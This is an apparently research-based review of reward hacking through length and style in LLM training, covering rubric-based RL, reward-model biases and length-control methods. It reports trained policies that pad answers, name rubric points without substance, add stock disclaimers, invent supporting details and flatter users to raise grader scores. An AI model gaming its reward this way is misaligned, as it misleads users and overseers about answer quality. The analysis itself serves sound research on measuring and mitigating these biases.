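Repetition also appears when a reward encourages length. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used a reward that depended on the correctness and length of a model's reasoning. When the model got few questions right, this reward pushed it towards longer reasoning. With enough training, the model began to repeat itself on hard questions instead of learning to solve them. A penalty on repeated word sequences made the reasoning shorter and improved test results. Because the reward still favored length,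 the repetition was a way to exploit length rather than a shift to another feature.

Some length controls could in principle reward repetition. SimPO, a variant of DPO, scores an answer by its average log-probability per token instead of the total. Suppose a 50-token answer has an average of −1.0. Adding 50 predictable tokens with an average of −0.2 raises the answer's average to −0.6. Repeated text is often predictable, so it could raise the score in the same way. But SimPO learns from fixed pairs of answers, so it would mainly reinforce repetition already present in the preferred answers. Counting repeated phrases in the model's answers before and after training would show whether repetition increases in practice.

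### What a checklist rewards

Many developers now train models using checklists, called rubrics, when a task has no single right answer. Each prompt has its own rubric. An AI grader marks each item as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of items met.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts. Their grader agreed with the majority vote of three stronger models on 92% of items, so most of the reward came from items that the answers actually met. The researchers also sorted 12,956 rubric items by what they required. The last two columns show how fully the policy met the items before and after training.

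| What the item asks for | Share of rubric weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| List several things | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Make a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Use a certain style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Be factually correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoid something | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

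The first five rows reward the presence of something and together carry 90.2% of the weight, while the last two carry 8.6%. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble.

The largest gain was in safety disclaimers. For example, one item requires the answer to tell the user to consult a healthcare provider before doing anything, which a single stock sentence can do in almost any answer. Mentions of a topic had the next largest gain, while specific statements, which require more knowledge, rose by only 12.6 points.

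Answers grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Three AI judges then rated them without seeing the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% without it.

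The judging instructions account for part of the fall in the correctness rating. Judges had to give a 7 to an answer with no errors, a 5 for one or two, a 3 for three or four, and a 1 for five or more, so an answer nearly three times as long would lose marks even if the same share of its claims were wrong. The researchers' analysis of individual claims fits this explanation. As the policy met more of the items that reward presence, its answers contained more wrong claims, but the share of wrong claims hardly changed. The extra errors may therefore come only from making more claims, but they still matter for a patient.

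The judges had instructions to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, which would also have lowered the overall ratings. Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence about the cause correlational, and they trained each version of the policy only once.

### Why a checklist encourages point-packing

Suppose someone asks about crushing chest pain, and the rubric has ten items of equal weight. One requires advice to call an ambulance immediately. The other nine cover possible causes, tests and lifestyle advice. An answer that gives only the urgent advice scores 10%, while one that covers everything else scores 90%. The policy can make up for missing the essential point by including easier ones.

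*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this incentive by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recording how the reward changed. Naming a rubric item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and adding relevant material that no item had asked for raised it by 22.7. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, no more than the roughly one-point change from a harmless paraphrase.

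These figures suggest how a length penalty could encourage a policy to pack points more densely. If naming a point takes less than about a third as many words as adding substance, a range of penalties would leave naming a point with a net gain in score but adding substance without one. And if the penalty for the words in the key recommendation exceeds about one point, the policy scores higher by deleting it. The researchers did not test this prediction directly.

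The incentive to name points was weaker outside medicine. Naming an item earned 32% as much credit as adding substance in medicine, 13% as much in dialogue, and no detectable credit in science or writing. Science items often required a derivation, which a policy can't supply just by mentioning a term.

### Does shortening the answers stop it?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also contains the closest thing to a test of length control in checklist training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured both coverage, the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training, and appropriateness. Appropriateness is the score on separate, physician-written criteria for whether the answer gets the important decision right.

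| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of items | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of items that must all be met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |

With the ordinary weighted sum, coverage rose, appropriateness fell by more than half, and answers became about four times as long. When told only that a baby had a fever, one trained policy wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care in a long answer.

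Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness. The shorter answers kept 3.8 of the 5.5 points of coverage gained in training. The policy may have packed its points more tightly, or the last few thousand characters of the longer answers may have added little. To tell which, the researchers would have had to count the points that each set of answers named but didn't explain. Unlike a penalty on every token, a hard limit doesn't affect answers that are already below it.

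Changing how the items were combined into a score worked better. In the fourth row of the table, the researchers kept the wording of every item but sorted the items into groups. An answer earned a group's weight only if it met every item in that group, so meeting an easy item could no longer make up for missing another in the same group. This recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The researchers' full method also rewrites each group and adds a condition under which the group fails, such as delaying urgent care. Policies trained this way averaged 9,800 characters, considerably more than the length-limited policy, but scored 36.8 on appropriateness.

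Length was therefore not the main problem in this experiment. Shortening the answers left the incentive to collect easy points intact, so it failed to fix an existing fault rather than creating a new one. The same kind of training lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing.

Length control has given better results in ordinary chat training. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that plain GRPO doubled Qwen3-8B's average answer length on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With a length-controlled version of GRPO, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Since average length hardly changed, the improvement must have come mostly from something else, perhaps better content or formatting that the benchmark's AI judge favours. Counting lists and bold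 text before and after training would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Rewarding only the sentences an answer needs

Another approach is to penalise padding directly. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats checklist coverage as recall, the share of the desired content that an answer includes. It adds a measure of precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct.

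To judge which sentences are necessary, they give each rubric item one unit of credit and divide it equally among the sentences that address it. If four sentences all tell the reader to drink water, each receives a quarter of the credit for that item. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit from all items reaches a threshold, which an AI grader sets for each answer. In the simplest version, the reward is then

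2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with 40% recall and 25% precision earns 0.31. If it keeps the same coverage but raises precision to 50%, it earns 0.44.

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts with several rewards. GPT-5.4 then compared each policy with the starting model, using Mahmoud and colleagues' judging instructions.

| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Average characters | Win rate over starting model |
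|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage, with two general items added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| A grader's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| Coverage and precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

One of the two general items required an answer to contain nothing repeated, padded or tangential, and the other required every claim to be correct. They made little difference, perhaps because a policy could fail both and still earn credit for everything else. The precision reward produced answers 62% shorter than the coverage reward did, without penalizing length, and kept most of the gain in recall. Since the judging instructions explicitly reward conciseness, they may exaggerate the difference in win rates.

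Even the starting model's answers contained a lot of padding. In a sample of 40, the method labelled 51% of the sentences unnecessary, and deleting 40% of all sentences hardly lowered recall. But the method calls a sentence unnecessary if it adds little to the rubric score, so it would also count a reassuring remark, or a useful warning that the rubric's writers had forgotten, as padding.

The precision reward may also encourage policies to pack more points into each sentence, because it counts sentences rather than words and a single sentence can earn credit from several items. One error makes the whole sentence count as incorrect, which discourages this, but only if the grader notices the error.

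## What do judges still prefer when two answers are equally long?

When two answers are about equally long, reward models still give higher scores to bold text and invented supporting details, and often to vague overviews over specific answers. AI judges also rate flattering answers higher. People also prefer well-structured answers, but they mostly dislike jargon and vagueness. A length control doesn't remove these preferences, so a policy could exploit them next. Longer answers are also preferred partly because they contain more information, and a control should keep that part of the preference.

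Researchers have three main ways to separate a preference for some other feature from a preference for length.

- They can rewrite an answer to add one feature, keep its length about the same, and see whether the score changes. This gives the best evidence about cause, although the model doing the rewriting may change other things too.
- They can compare answers from the same band of lengths, such as 200 to 400 words. The answers are natural, but they differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to say which difference the judge cared about.
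- They can collect votes on ordinary pairs of answers and use a regression to estimate the effects of length and other features. This works with votes from real users, but it separates only the features that someone has measured.

### Triple spaces and invented evidence

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used rewriting to search for unwanted preferences in Skywork Llama 8B, the reward model from the GRPO experiment with a token penalty. Their audit found 10 biases among 17 candidates.

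They wrote 20 topics, such as questions about made-up events and requests for TikTok ideas. For each topic, a language model read sampled answers along with their scores and proposed features that the high-scoring answers had in common. Another model then added each feature to existing answers, with instructions to make minimal changes and keep the approximate length, style and tone. The researchers calculated two numbers for each feature:

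reward effect = average of (score with the feature − score without it)

judge win rate = how often the judge preferred the version with the feature

A feature counted as a bias if it raised the reward but the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred responses with it less than 50% of the time. The search kept the most promising features, generated variations on them and tested those.

Seventeen candidates from seven topics survived. The researchers then tested them on new prompts with three different rewriting models, and ten were statistically significant on both measures. Because all 17 had already passed a similar test on other prompts, this result shows how well the search's discoveries held up, not that most features of an answer are biases.

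A policy is more likely to exploit a feature it already sometimes produces. The table shows the share of ordinary sampled answers that had each of six candidate features.

| Candidate feature | Already present |
|---|---|
| Tells a believer in a conspiracy theory that vigilance shows responsible scepticism | 33.1% |
| Uses long bullet points where TikTok calls for short lines | 29.7% |
| Claims to have run a search and reports the findings | 14.8% |
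| Claims to learn continuously from conversations | 10.2% |
| Quotes a named official or agency without a citation | 1.6% |
| Puts three spaces between words | 0.0% |

The search found triple spaces by chance. A typo in one sampled answer led to tests of spelling errors (which changed the reward by −0.40 points), repeated words (−0.76) and extra spaces (+0.91). Triple spaces, tested in the next stage, raised the reward by 0.41 points, although the judge preferred the spaced version only 3% of the time. A length correction based on characters, like the one Huang and colleagues fitted, would penalize the extra spaces, but one based on words would not. Since none of the sampled answers had triple spaces, a policy might never discover them in training.

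Invented evidence is a more serious problem. After the search found the uncited quotation, Wang and colleagues wrote a broader feature by hand, specific details about an event that never happened. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of that size corresponds to a 93% chance of being preferred, but the judge preferred the altered answer only 15.6% of the time.

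The researchers also tested seven kinds of formatting. This time they told the rewriting models to preserve the facts and all other formatting as well as the length. On 512 varied prompts, the reward model favoured only bold text. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it strongly favoured lists too. An audit that averages over many topics can therefore miss a preference that a policy could exploit on one of them.

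These comparisons hold length only roughly fixed, because some features, such as ending with "Hope this helps!", are hard to add without adding words. The judge's opinion is also an imperfect standard. The candidate features included advice to see a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory was causing distress, and brief explanations of technical terms in brackets. Many readers would welcome either. The researchers removed candidates that they thought people would not mind, but they did not ask outside raters.

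*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a smaller search for superficial cues, based on 50 pairs of answers scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. The researchers then added the cues they found to rejected answers without changing the substance. Further training on pairs with these edited answers made three reward models more resistant to such cues. *One Bias After Another* reports that reward models favour the writing styles of particular language models. Such a style may be spread across word choice, tone and structure, so a developer who tracks only a few simple counts could miss it.

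### What people think of the same changes

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared the preferences of reward models and AI judges with those of people. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to add a feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites, not the original, so any other changes GPT-4o tends to make when rewriting should appear in both.

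Each of the five features had 100 pairs of answers, and a majority vote of three people decided each pair. Online workers rated the pairs for every feature except vagueness. The vagueness questions concerned language-processing research, and the researchers rated those pairs themselves. The reward-model figures are averages over four models trained on the same collection of comparisons.

| Version with more… | Reward models chose it | People chose it | Agreement among raters |
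|---|---|---|---|
| Structure, such as lists | 89.5% | about as often | 80.7% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | 85.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 77.3% |
| Agreement with the user | slightly less often than people | about 50% | 74.1% |
| Words | 60.1% | 33.7% | 71.9% |

The reward models' preference for structure matched people's. If a length control led a policy to replace rambling prose with clear lists, many readers would probably be pleased, at least until the lists became excessive.

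The reward models showed almost no overall preference between jargon and plain language, whereas people usually preferred plain language. The models' choices also differed from the majority human choice on more than half of the pairs. If the models and people had chosen independently at the rates in the table, they would have differed on about 49%. The reward models therefore did no better than chance at identifying which answers people thought jargon had made worse.

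The vague answers touched on many aspects of a topic without explaining any of them. For example, one answer to a question about how researchers had studied the generation of clarifying questions listed objectives, data, methods, applications and challenges in general terms. People preferred an answer that discussed specific technical developments, but the reward model scored the list higher. This resembles the incentive that checklists create to name points without explaining them, and it occurred even though the instructions asked for answers of roughly the same length.

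The three AI judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded) preferred the more agreeable answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. If a length control made a policy more sycophantic, a judge with this preference could score the change as an improvement, and adjusting the win rate for length would not reveal the mistake.

However, some of the judges' preference for flattery could be a preference for longer answers, because the instructions for adding agreement did not require the same length and praise usually takes extra words. The same applies to the structure pairs, although lists need not be longer than prose.

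The human votes are also less reliable than the agreement figures suggest. A unanimous vote counted as 100% agreement and a two-to-one vote as 67%, and the researchers left out ties and three-way splits. Three raters who chose between the two answers by tossing coins would average 75%. The exact chance level is uncertain because raters could also declare a tie, but agreement on length and sycophancy was clearly low. The majority vote is much more reliable for vagueness, where the three researchers were often unanimous.

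The reward models may have learned to tolerate jargon because it accompanies other features that annotators prefer. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Yet people chose the version with more jargon only 20.9% of the time when the rest of the answer was much the same. Expert answers may contain both jargon and better information, and ordinary comparisons do not show which of the two led annotators to choose them.

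### Length as a sign of information

Length raises the same difficulty. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. They divide an answer's quality into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and politeness, which don't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which Hu and colleagues estimate with a measure of entropy. This measure tends to be higher when the text is more varied, but it doesn't capture whether the information is true or useful.

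To test the idea, they changed the instructions to GPT-4 and had a GPT-4 judge compare the resulting answers with GPT-4's ordinary ones on AlpacaEval. In one test, they repeated an answer three times, which tripled its length without adding information, and it lost more often than it won. Answers that were biased, illogical or offensive also lost clearly, even though their information mass was similar to that of ordinary answers. When the instructions asked for more or less detail without changing desirability, the more informative answers won more often.

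Twenty-five professionals and researchers from the technology industry preferred GPT-4's concise answers over its ordinary ones 10.8% of the time, and its detailed answers over its ordinary ones 61.6% of the time. The judge's figures were similar, at 16.0% and 65.8%. This suggests that people share at least part of an AI judge's preference for longer answers.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters, by contrast, preferred the longer version only about a third of the time. The results probably differ because the researchers lengthened the answers differently. Bharadwaj and colleagues' instruction was to lengthen the answer but "change *nothing* else", which invites padding, whereas Hu and colleagues asked for comprehensive coverage. The reward models chose the padded version 60% of the time, which is a better example of verbosity exploitation than a preference for a thorough answer.

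This distinction affects what a length control should do. A fixed penalty per token lowers the score of a useful explanation as much as that of equally long padding. Lamparth and colleagues accept that length can carry information about quality, in which case their framework may classify it as a relevant feature rather than a spurious one. They also warn that removing such a feature can lower quality, and that weakening the correction may not be enough to restore it.

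### Comparing answers in the same length band

Hu and colleagues then tried to remove the advantage of length by changing the reference answer. They divided lengths into five bands, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000 words, and had GPT-4 write a reference answer in each band for every AlpacaEval instruction. They could then compare a model's 150-word answer with a reference of at most 200 words, instead of one from the ordinary set, which averages 364 words.

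The table shows how people voted with and without this matching. "Enhanced" answers came from a prompt with instructions to be detailed, relevant and logical. The last column gives the length-controlled win rate from the GPT-4 judge's choices.

| Model and answers | People, ordinary reference | People, same length band | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 35.2% |
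| GPT-4, detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4, enhanced | 66.7% | 58.9% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7% | 7.2% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1% | 42.0% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, enhanced | 53.5% | 51.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.2% | 8.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 45.5% | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, enhanced | 46.6% | 43.2% | 40.6% |

For GPT-4, matching answers by length cut the gap between concise and enhanced answers from 56 percentage points to 29, so length differences seem to account for about half of the gap. For the other two models, matching hardly changed the gap, and their concise answers lost heavily even to references in the same length band.

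The width of the bands may be one reason. References in the shortest band averaged 146 words, so a concise answer of 40 words might be matched with a reference more than three times as long. Narrower bands would give a fairer comparison but would require many more reference answers.

Within these bands, the GPT-4 judge's win rates were within about 1.2 percentage points of people's for all nine sets of answers. This is encouraging, but two win rates can match even if the judge and the people prefer different answers. Close win rates also don't rule out biases that the judge shares with people, or biases towards features that the three prompts did not change.

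Matching can also show how much of a training method's apparent benefit comes from length. Hu and colleagues compared the Tülu 2 open chat models before and after DPO. DPO had made their answers roughly 40% longer. The figures are gains in win rate, in percentage points, as judged by GPT-4.

| Model size | Gain with ordinary references | Gain within length bands |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 4.7 | 3.2 |
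| 13 billion | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| 70 billion | 8.3 | 7.0 |

Between two-thirds and five-sixths of the gain remained. This remainder could come from better content or from more bold text and lists, which the GPT-4 judges described earlier also favour.

### Leaks in the length-controlled win rate

The length-controlled win rate should stay about the same when a model gives equally good answers at different lengths. Hu and colleagues' reference answers are a demanding test of this, because GPT-4 wrote them all to the same instructions and only the requested length changed. The next table compares them with GPT-4's ordinary answers.

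| Requested words | Actual average | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The adjustment removes most of the effect of length. Between the first and fourth rows, the ordinary win rate rises by 50 percentage points and the adjusted rate by less than 11. But in the last row the adjusted rate falls by 18 points, while the ordinary rate falls by only four. A model could therefore gain or lose many places on a leaderboard through the length of its answers alone.

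Some of this variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a 146-word answer can leave out something important and a 913-word answer can become repetitive or inconsistent. But the size of the last drop suggests a problem with the regression. When nearly every answer is far longer than its reference, the length term takes almost the same value for all of them. The data then provide little evidence for separating the effect of length on wins from the effect of the model itself, so the result depends heavily on assumptions about equal-length answers, which are rare in the data.

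Hu and colleagues point out that length-controlled win rates also differ sharply from human votes. For GPT-4's concise answers, the adjusted rate was 35.2%, while people preferred them 10.8% of the time. That comparison is a poor test of the adjustment, which estimates how the answers would have fared at equal length. The votes within length bands are a better test, and using them reduces the gap from 24 points to six.

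Even by that measure, the errors follow a pattern. The adjusted rate in the earlier table is higher than people's within-band rate for all three sets of concise answers and lower for all six sets of longer ones. The adjustment seems to favor short answers too much, although the wide bands may exaggerate this for the shortest ones. If so, a length control that made a policy's answers much shorter could raise the policy's length-controlled win rate without improving the answers. The risk should be smaller for policies whose answers stay close to the reference in length.

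### Adjusting people's votes for style

Chatbot Arena applies a similar adjustment to the votes of its human users. Its operators introduced it in 2024 under the name style control. An ordinary Arena ranking uses the Bradley-Terry formula to give each model a strength. Style control adds differences in length and in Markdown, the symbols that produce headings, bold text and lists. In simplified form:

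log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + a × (difference in length) + b × (difference in formatting)

The regression estimates the strengths and the weights a and b together. The ranking uses only the strengths, which describe how the models would compare if their answers had the same measured style.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, a log-odds of 0.41. Their answers are equally long, but A uses more formatting, which contributes 0.30 of the 0.41. With equal formatting, the log-odds would be 0.11 and A would win about 53% of votes, so most of A's lead came from its formatting.

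Lamparth and colleagues note that controlling for length reorders rankings based on human votes. People's preferences are therefore sensitive to style too, and a reward model trained on these votes can learn that bias even without an AI judge. But a vote for a well-formatted answer is not necessarily a mistake, and the regression cannot separate a preference for length from a preference for the extra information a longer answer contains. A style-controlled ranking is useful for comparing models, but the original votes may be closer to what users want.

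### When the wrong answer looks better

Another kind of test measures how often a reward model picks the better answer when style favours the worse one. RM-Bench does this with answers whose correctness is known. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports results on RM-Bench's hard comparisons and on pairs built from Chatbot Arena votes in which people's preferences conflict with style. The paper develops a way to correct reward models, but the table shows the five models before any correction.

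| Reward model | RM-Bench, hard comparisons | Arena style conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 1.7B | 60.0% | 22.9% |
| InternLM2 7B | 58.3% | 50.7% |
| GRM 8B | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| GRM 3B | 48.9% | 36.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6% | 20.3% |

A scorer that ignored both style and content would get about 50%, and one that always followed style would get close to zero. On RM-Bench, the reward models averaged 52.5%, so an attractive style cancelled out nearly all of their ability to recognise the correct answer. On the Arena pairs, four of the five models usually preferred the answer with the more attractive style over the one voters chose. RM-Mistral-7B did worst on both sets.

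The five models rank quite differently on the two sets. The Skywork model was the best on RM-Bench but the second worst on the Arena pairs, so resistance to style on one benchmark may not carry over to the other.

Neither result isolates a preference at equal length, because length is one of the features that can make the worse answer look attractive. The Arena figures could also make the reward models look worse than they are, because votes that go against style tend to be mistaken more often than other votes. Suppose the better answer also has the more attractive style in 70% of pairs, and voters pick the better answer 80% of the time regardless of style. Then 37% of the votes that go against style would be mistakes, compared with 20% of all votes. Even a perfect reward model would agree with only 63% of the votes that go against style. In this example, though, a model that scored 20% would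 still be following style far too often.

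## Do the quality gains survive, and do people see them?

Policies trained with a length control often beat policies trained on the uncorrected reward. Some win with answers of about the same length, so shorter answers don't fully explain the gain. But most of the evidence comes from AI judges and very little from people. Results also depend on how researchers choose which policies to compare, which helps explain why one method, ODIN, looks clearly better in one paper, about even in another and harmful in a third.

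### Better answers at the same length

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) splits a reward model's score into one part for quality and another for length, much as Zhang, Xiong and colleagues' correction does for bold text and lists. It also adds |w_Q · w_L| to the loss, where w_Q and w_L are the weights that the quality and length outputs apply to the model's internal state. This term is zero when the two weight vectors are perpendicular. Policy training then uses only the quality score.

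To test the policies, Chen and colleagues trained many copies of Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, with different learning rates, KL penalties and other settings. Some copies used ODIN's quality score and others an ordinary reward. GPT-4 compared each policy with Vicuna-7B itself on 300 open-ended prompts, which gave this score:

score = 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / comparisons

Each policy then became a point on a graph of score against average answer length. The upper edge of a method's points shows its best score at each length. If ODIN's edge is higher at 230 tokens, its advantage there can't come from longer answers on average.

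The best policies trained with ODIN scored higher than the best trained with the ordinary reward at every length from 210 tokens upward, both with PPO and with a simpler algorithm called ReMax. (Vicuna-7B averaged 220 tokens before training.) The comparison favoured the ordinary reward, because its policies could also use a length penalty and a cap on rewards. The researchers also tried more settings for it, and the best of many policies tends to look better than the best of a few.

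Adding a length penalty to the ordinary reward also increased its advantage, but by less than ODIN did. Tuning PPO was less reliable. A heavier KL penalty stopped answers from getting longer but lowered the score. Limiting the size of each policy update added about 2.5 points, but the effect became inconsistent when the researchers also capped the rewards.

An example chosen by Chen and colleagues gives an idea of what ODIN's policies left out. When the user asked for a proof that 3 + 5 = 9, the ODIN policy took 18 tokens to point out that the sum is 8. A policy trained on the ordinary reward with a length penalty took 69 tokens to make the same point, because it also reminded the user that this is a basic fact, said it was glad to help and invited more questions.

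### How much of the preference for length was left?

ODIN's reward model appeared to ignore length almost completely. The correlation between its score and length fell from 0.45 to −0.03, while its accuracy on human comparisons fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the correlation is pooled across prompts, which can hide a strong preference for length among answers to the same prompt.

The accuracy figures suggest that ODIN still favored longer answers more than annotators did. It agreed with annotators 82.4% of the time when they had chosen the longer answer, but only 45.4% of the time when they had chosen the shorter one. Annotators chose the longer answer in 66% of the pairs, so ODIN must have chosen it in about 73%, compared with about 78% for the ordinary reward model. ODIN had therefore removed less than half of the ordinary model's excess over the annotators' rate, yet the policies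 still improved.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, came closer to the annotators' own rate. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, including its bias.
2. Train a tiny second network, with about 6,400 parameters, to predict the reward from the answer's length alone.
3. Let the two take turns, eight steps at a time. The reward model learns to predict annotators' choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions, and the small network relearns whatever link with length remains.

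In a set of Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, annotators chose the longer answer in 58% of pairs. By the same calculation as before, an ordinary reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B scored the longer answer higher in about 65% of pairs, a version of ODIN in 63% and FiMi-RM in 57%.

In the small network's fit, reward rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off. A fixed penalty per token would therefore correct too little among short answers and too much among long ones. But the shape of the curve may not matter much in practice. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the network with a straight line, the length-controlled win rate under best-of-8 sampling fell only from 72.6% to 71.7%.

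They then used the reward models to train policies or to select answers. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with the starting model's answers to AlpacaEval's instructions. Each cell lists the ordinary reward model's figure, then FiMi-RM's.

| Setting | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 61.7%; 67.3% | 58.6%; 62.2% | 1,089; 757 |
| DPO, Gemma 2 9B | 59.8%; 61.6% | 57.4%; 59.5% | 1,135; 773 |
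| SimPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7%; 58.8% | 53.7%; 55.0% | 711; 549 |
| GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7%; 75.9% | 58.8%; 67.4% | 1,285; 999 |
| Best-of-8, reward models trained on more varied data | 68.7%; 71.7% | 62.0%; 66.6% | 1,627; 1,595 |

In the four training runs, FiMi-RM made answers 22–32% shorter, yet the ordinary win rate held steady or rose. GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, so the shorter ones had to be better in some other respect to break even. The best-of-8 row is the cleanest test of whether the gain is only brevity, because the answers were almost equally long. FiMi-RM's still won three points more often. With 805 instructions, a single win rate has a 95% margin of error of about three and a half points, so no row is conclusive alone, but all five point the same way, which is more persuasive.

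These results don't rule out displacement. GPT-4 also gives higher ratings to responses with bold text and lists, and FiMi-RM corrects only for length, so a policy that replaced padding with formatting could produce every number in the table.

### Half the length and more wins

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) reports the largest gain. The study began with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers to change either the length or the meaning while holding the other fixed.

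If a reward model prefers a longer response A to a response B, but switches to B once A is cut to B's length, its original choice probably depended on length. Kim and colleagues labelled a pair as biased if more than half of such comparisons reversed the choice, which happened for 47% of the pairs. They then trained new reward models on about 412,000 comparisons built from the biased pairs, in which B was preferred to the shortened A, and A was preferred to an equally long version with worse content.

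They trained policies with PPO, starting from a three-billion-parameter model, and compared them with Llama 2 7B Chat on AlpacaEval.

| Policy | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 25.7% | 17.0% | 2,061 |
| Ordinary reward model | 28.5% | 19.0% | 2,048 |
| Same reward model, retrained on rewritten pairs | 32.6% | 37.2% | 1,118 |
| ODIN | 11.3% | 12.2% | 1,026 |

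Retraining the reward model shortened the answers by 45% and still raised the ordinary win rate by four points. The length-controlled win rate nearly doubled, but tests by Hu and colleagues suggested that this measure favors short answers, so the four-point gain is the safer figure.

It is not obvious why the method worked so well. The retrained reward model picked the better answer in only 50.6% of RewardBench pairs, which is about chance, and the ordinary one did so in 48.6%. The new labels came from a reward model's reversals, not new human choices. Also, in both kinds of comparison described above, an original answer beats one that GPT-4o-mini rewrote. The reward model could therefore have lowered its loss by learning to recognise rewritten text, which would be the kind of new surface feature that worries critics of length control.

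Brevity alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because the ODIN policy wrote equally short answers and did far worse. But the ODIN run may have failed, which makes the comparison less convincing and the result weak evidence about ODIN itself. Kim and colleagues rebuilt ODIN on a different base model and trained its policy with a different PPO library from the one they used for their own policies. Their description also gives conflicting settings, with a limit of 128 tokens per answer in the text and 1,024 in a table, and two learning rates that differ by a factor of ten. The ODIN policy ended up worse than it was before training, which never happened to the best ODIN policies in the original work.

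### At the same step or at the same length?

A more careful re-test of ODIN also produced unimpressive results. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo et al., 2025) trained four reward models on WebGPT and used each to train Vicuna-7B with PPO. The four were an ordinary reward model, one trained on length-balanced data, ODIN, and a new model that adjusts the value of length to the prompt. GPT-4o compared each of the other three policies with the one trained on the ordinary reward.

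| Policy | Average tokens | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 198 | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| Ordinary reward | 261 | – | – | – |
| Balanced data | 125 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| Prompt-dependent | 228 | 37% | 35% | 28% |

Singhal and colleagues balanced the same dataset but reported no policy result for it. Here, balancing made answers much shorter than before training, and the judge clearly preferred the ordinary policy to the balanced one. ODIN roughly tied with the ordinary policy, and the prompt-dependent method beat it.

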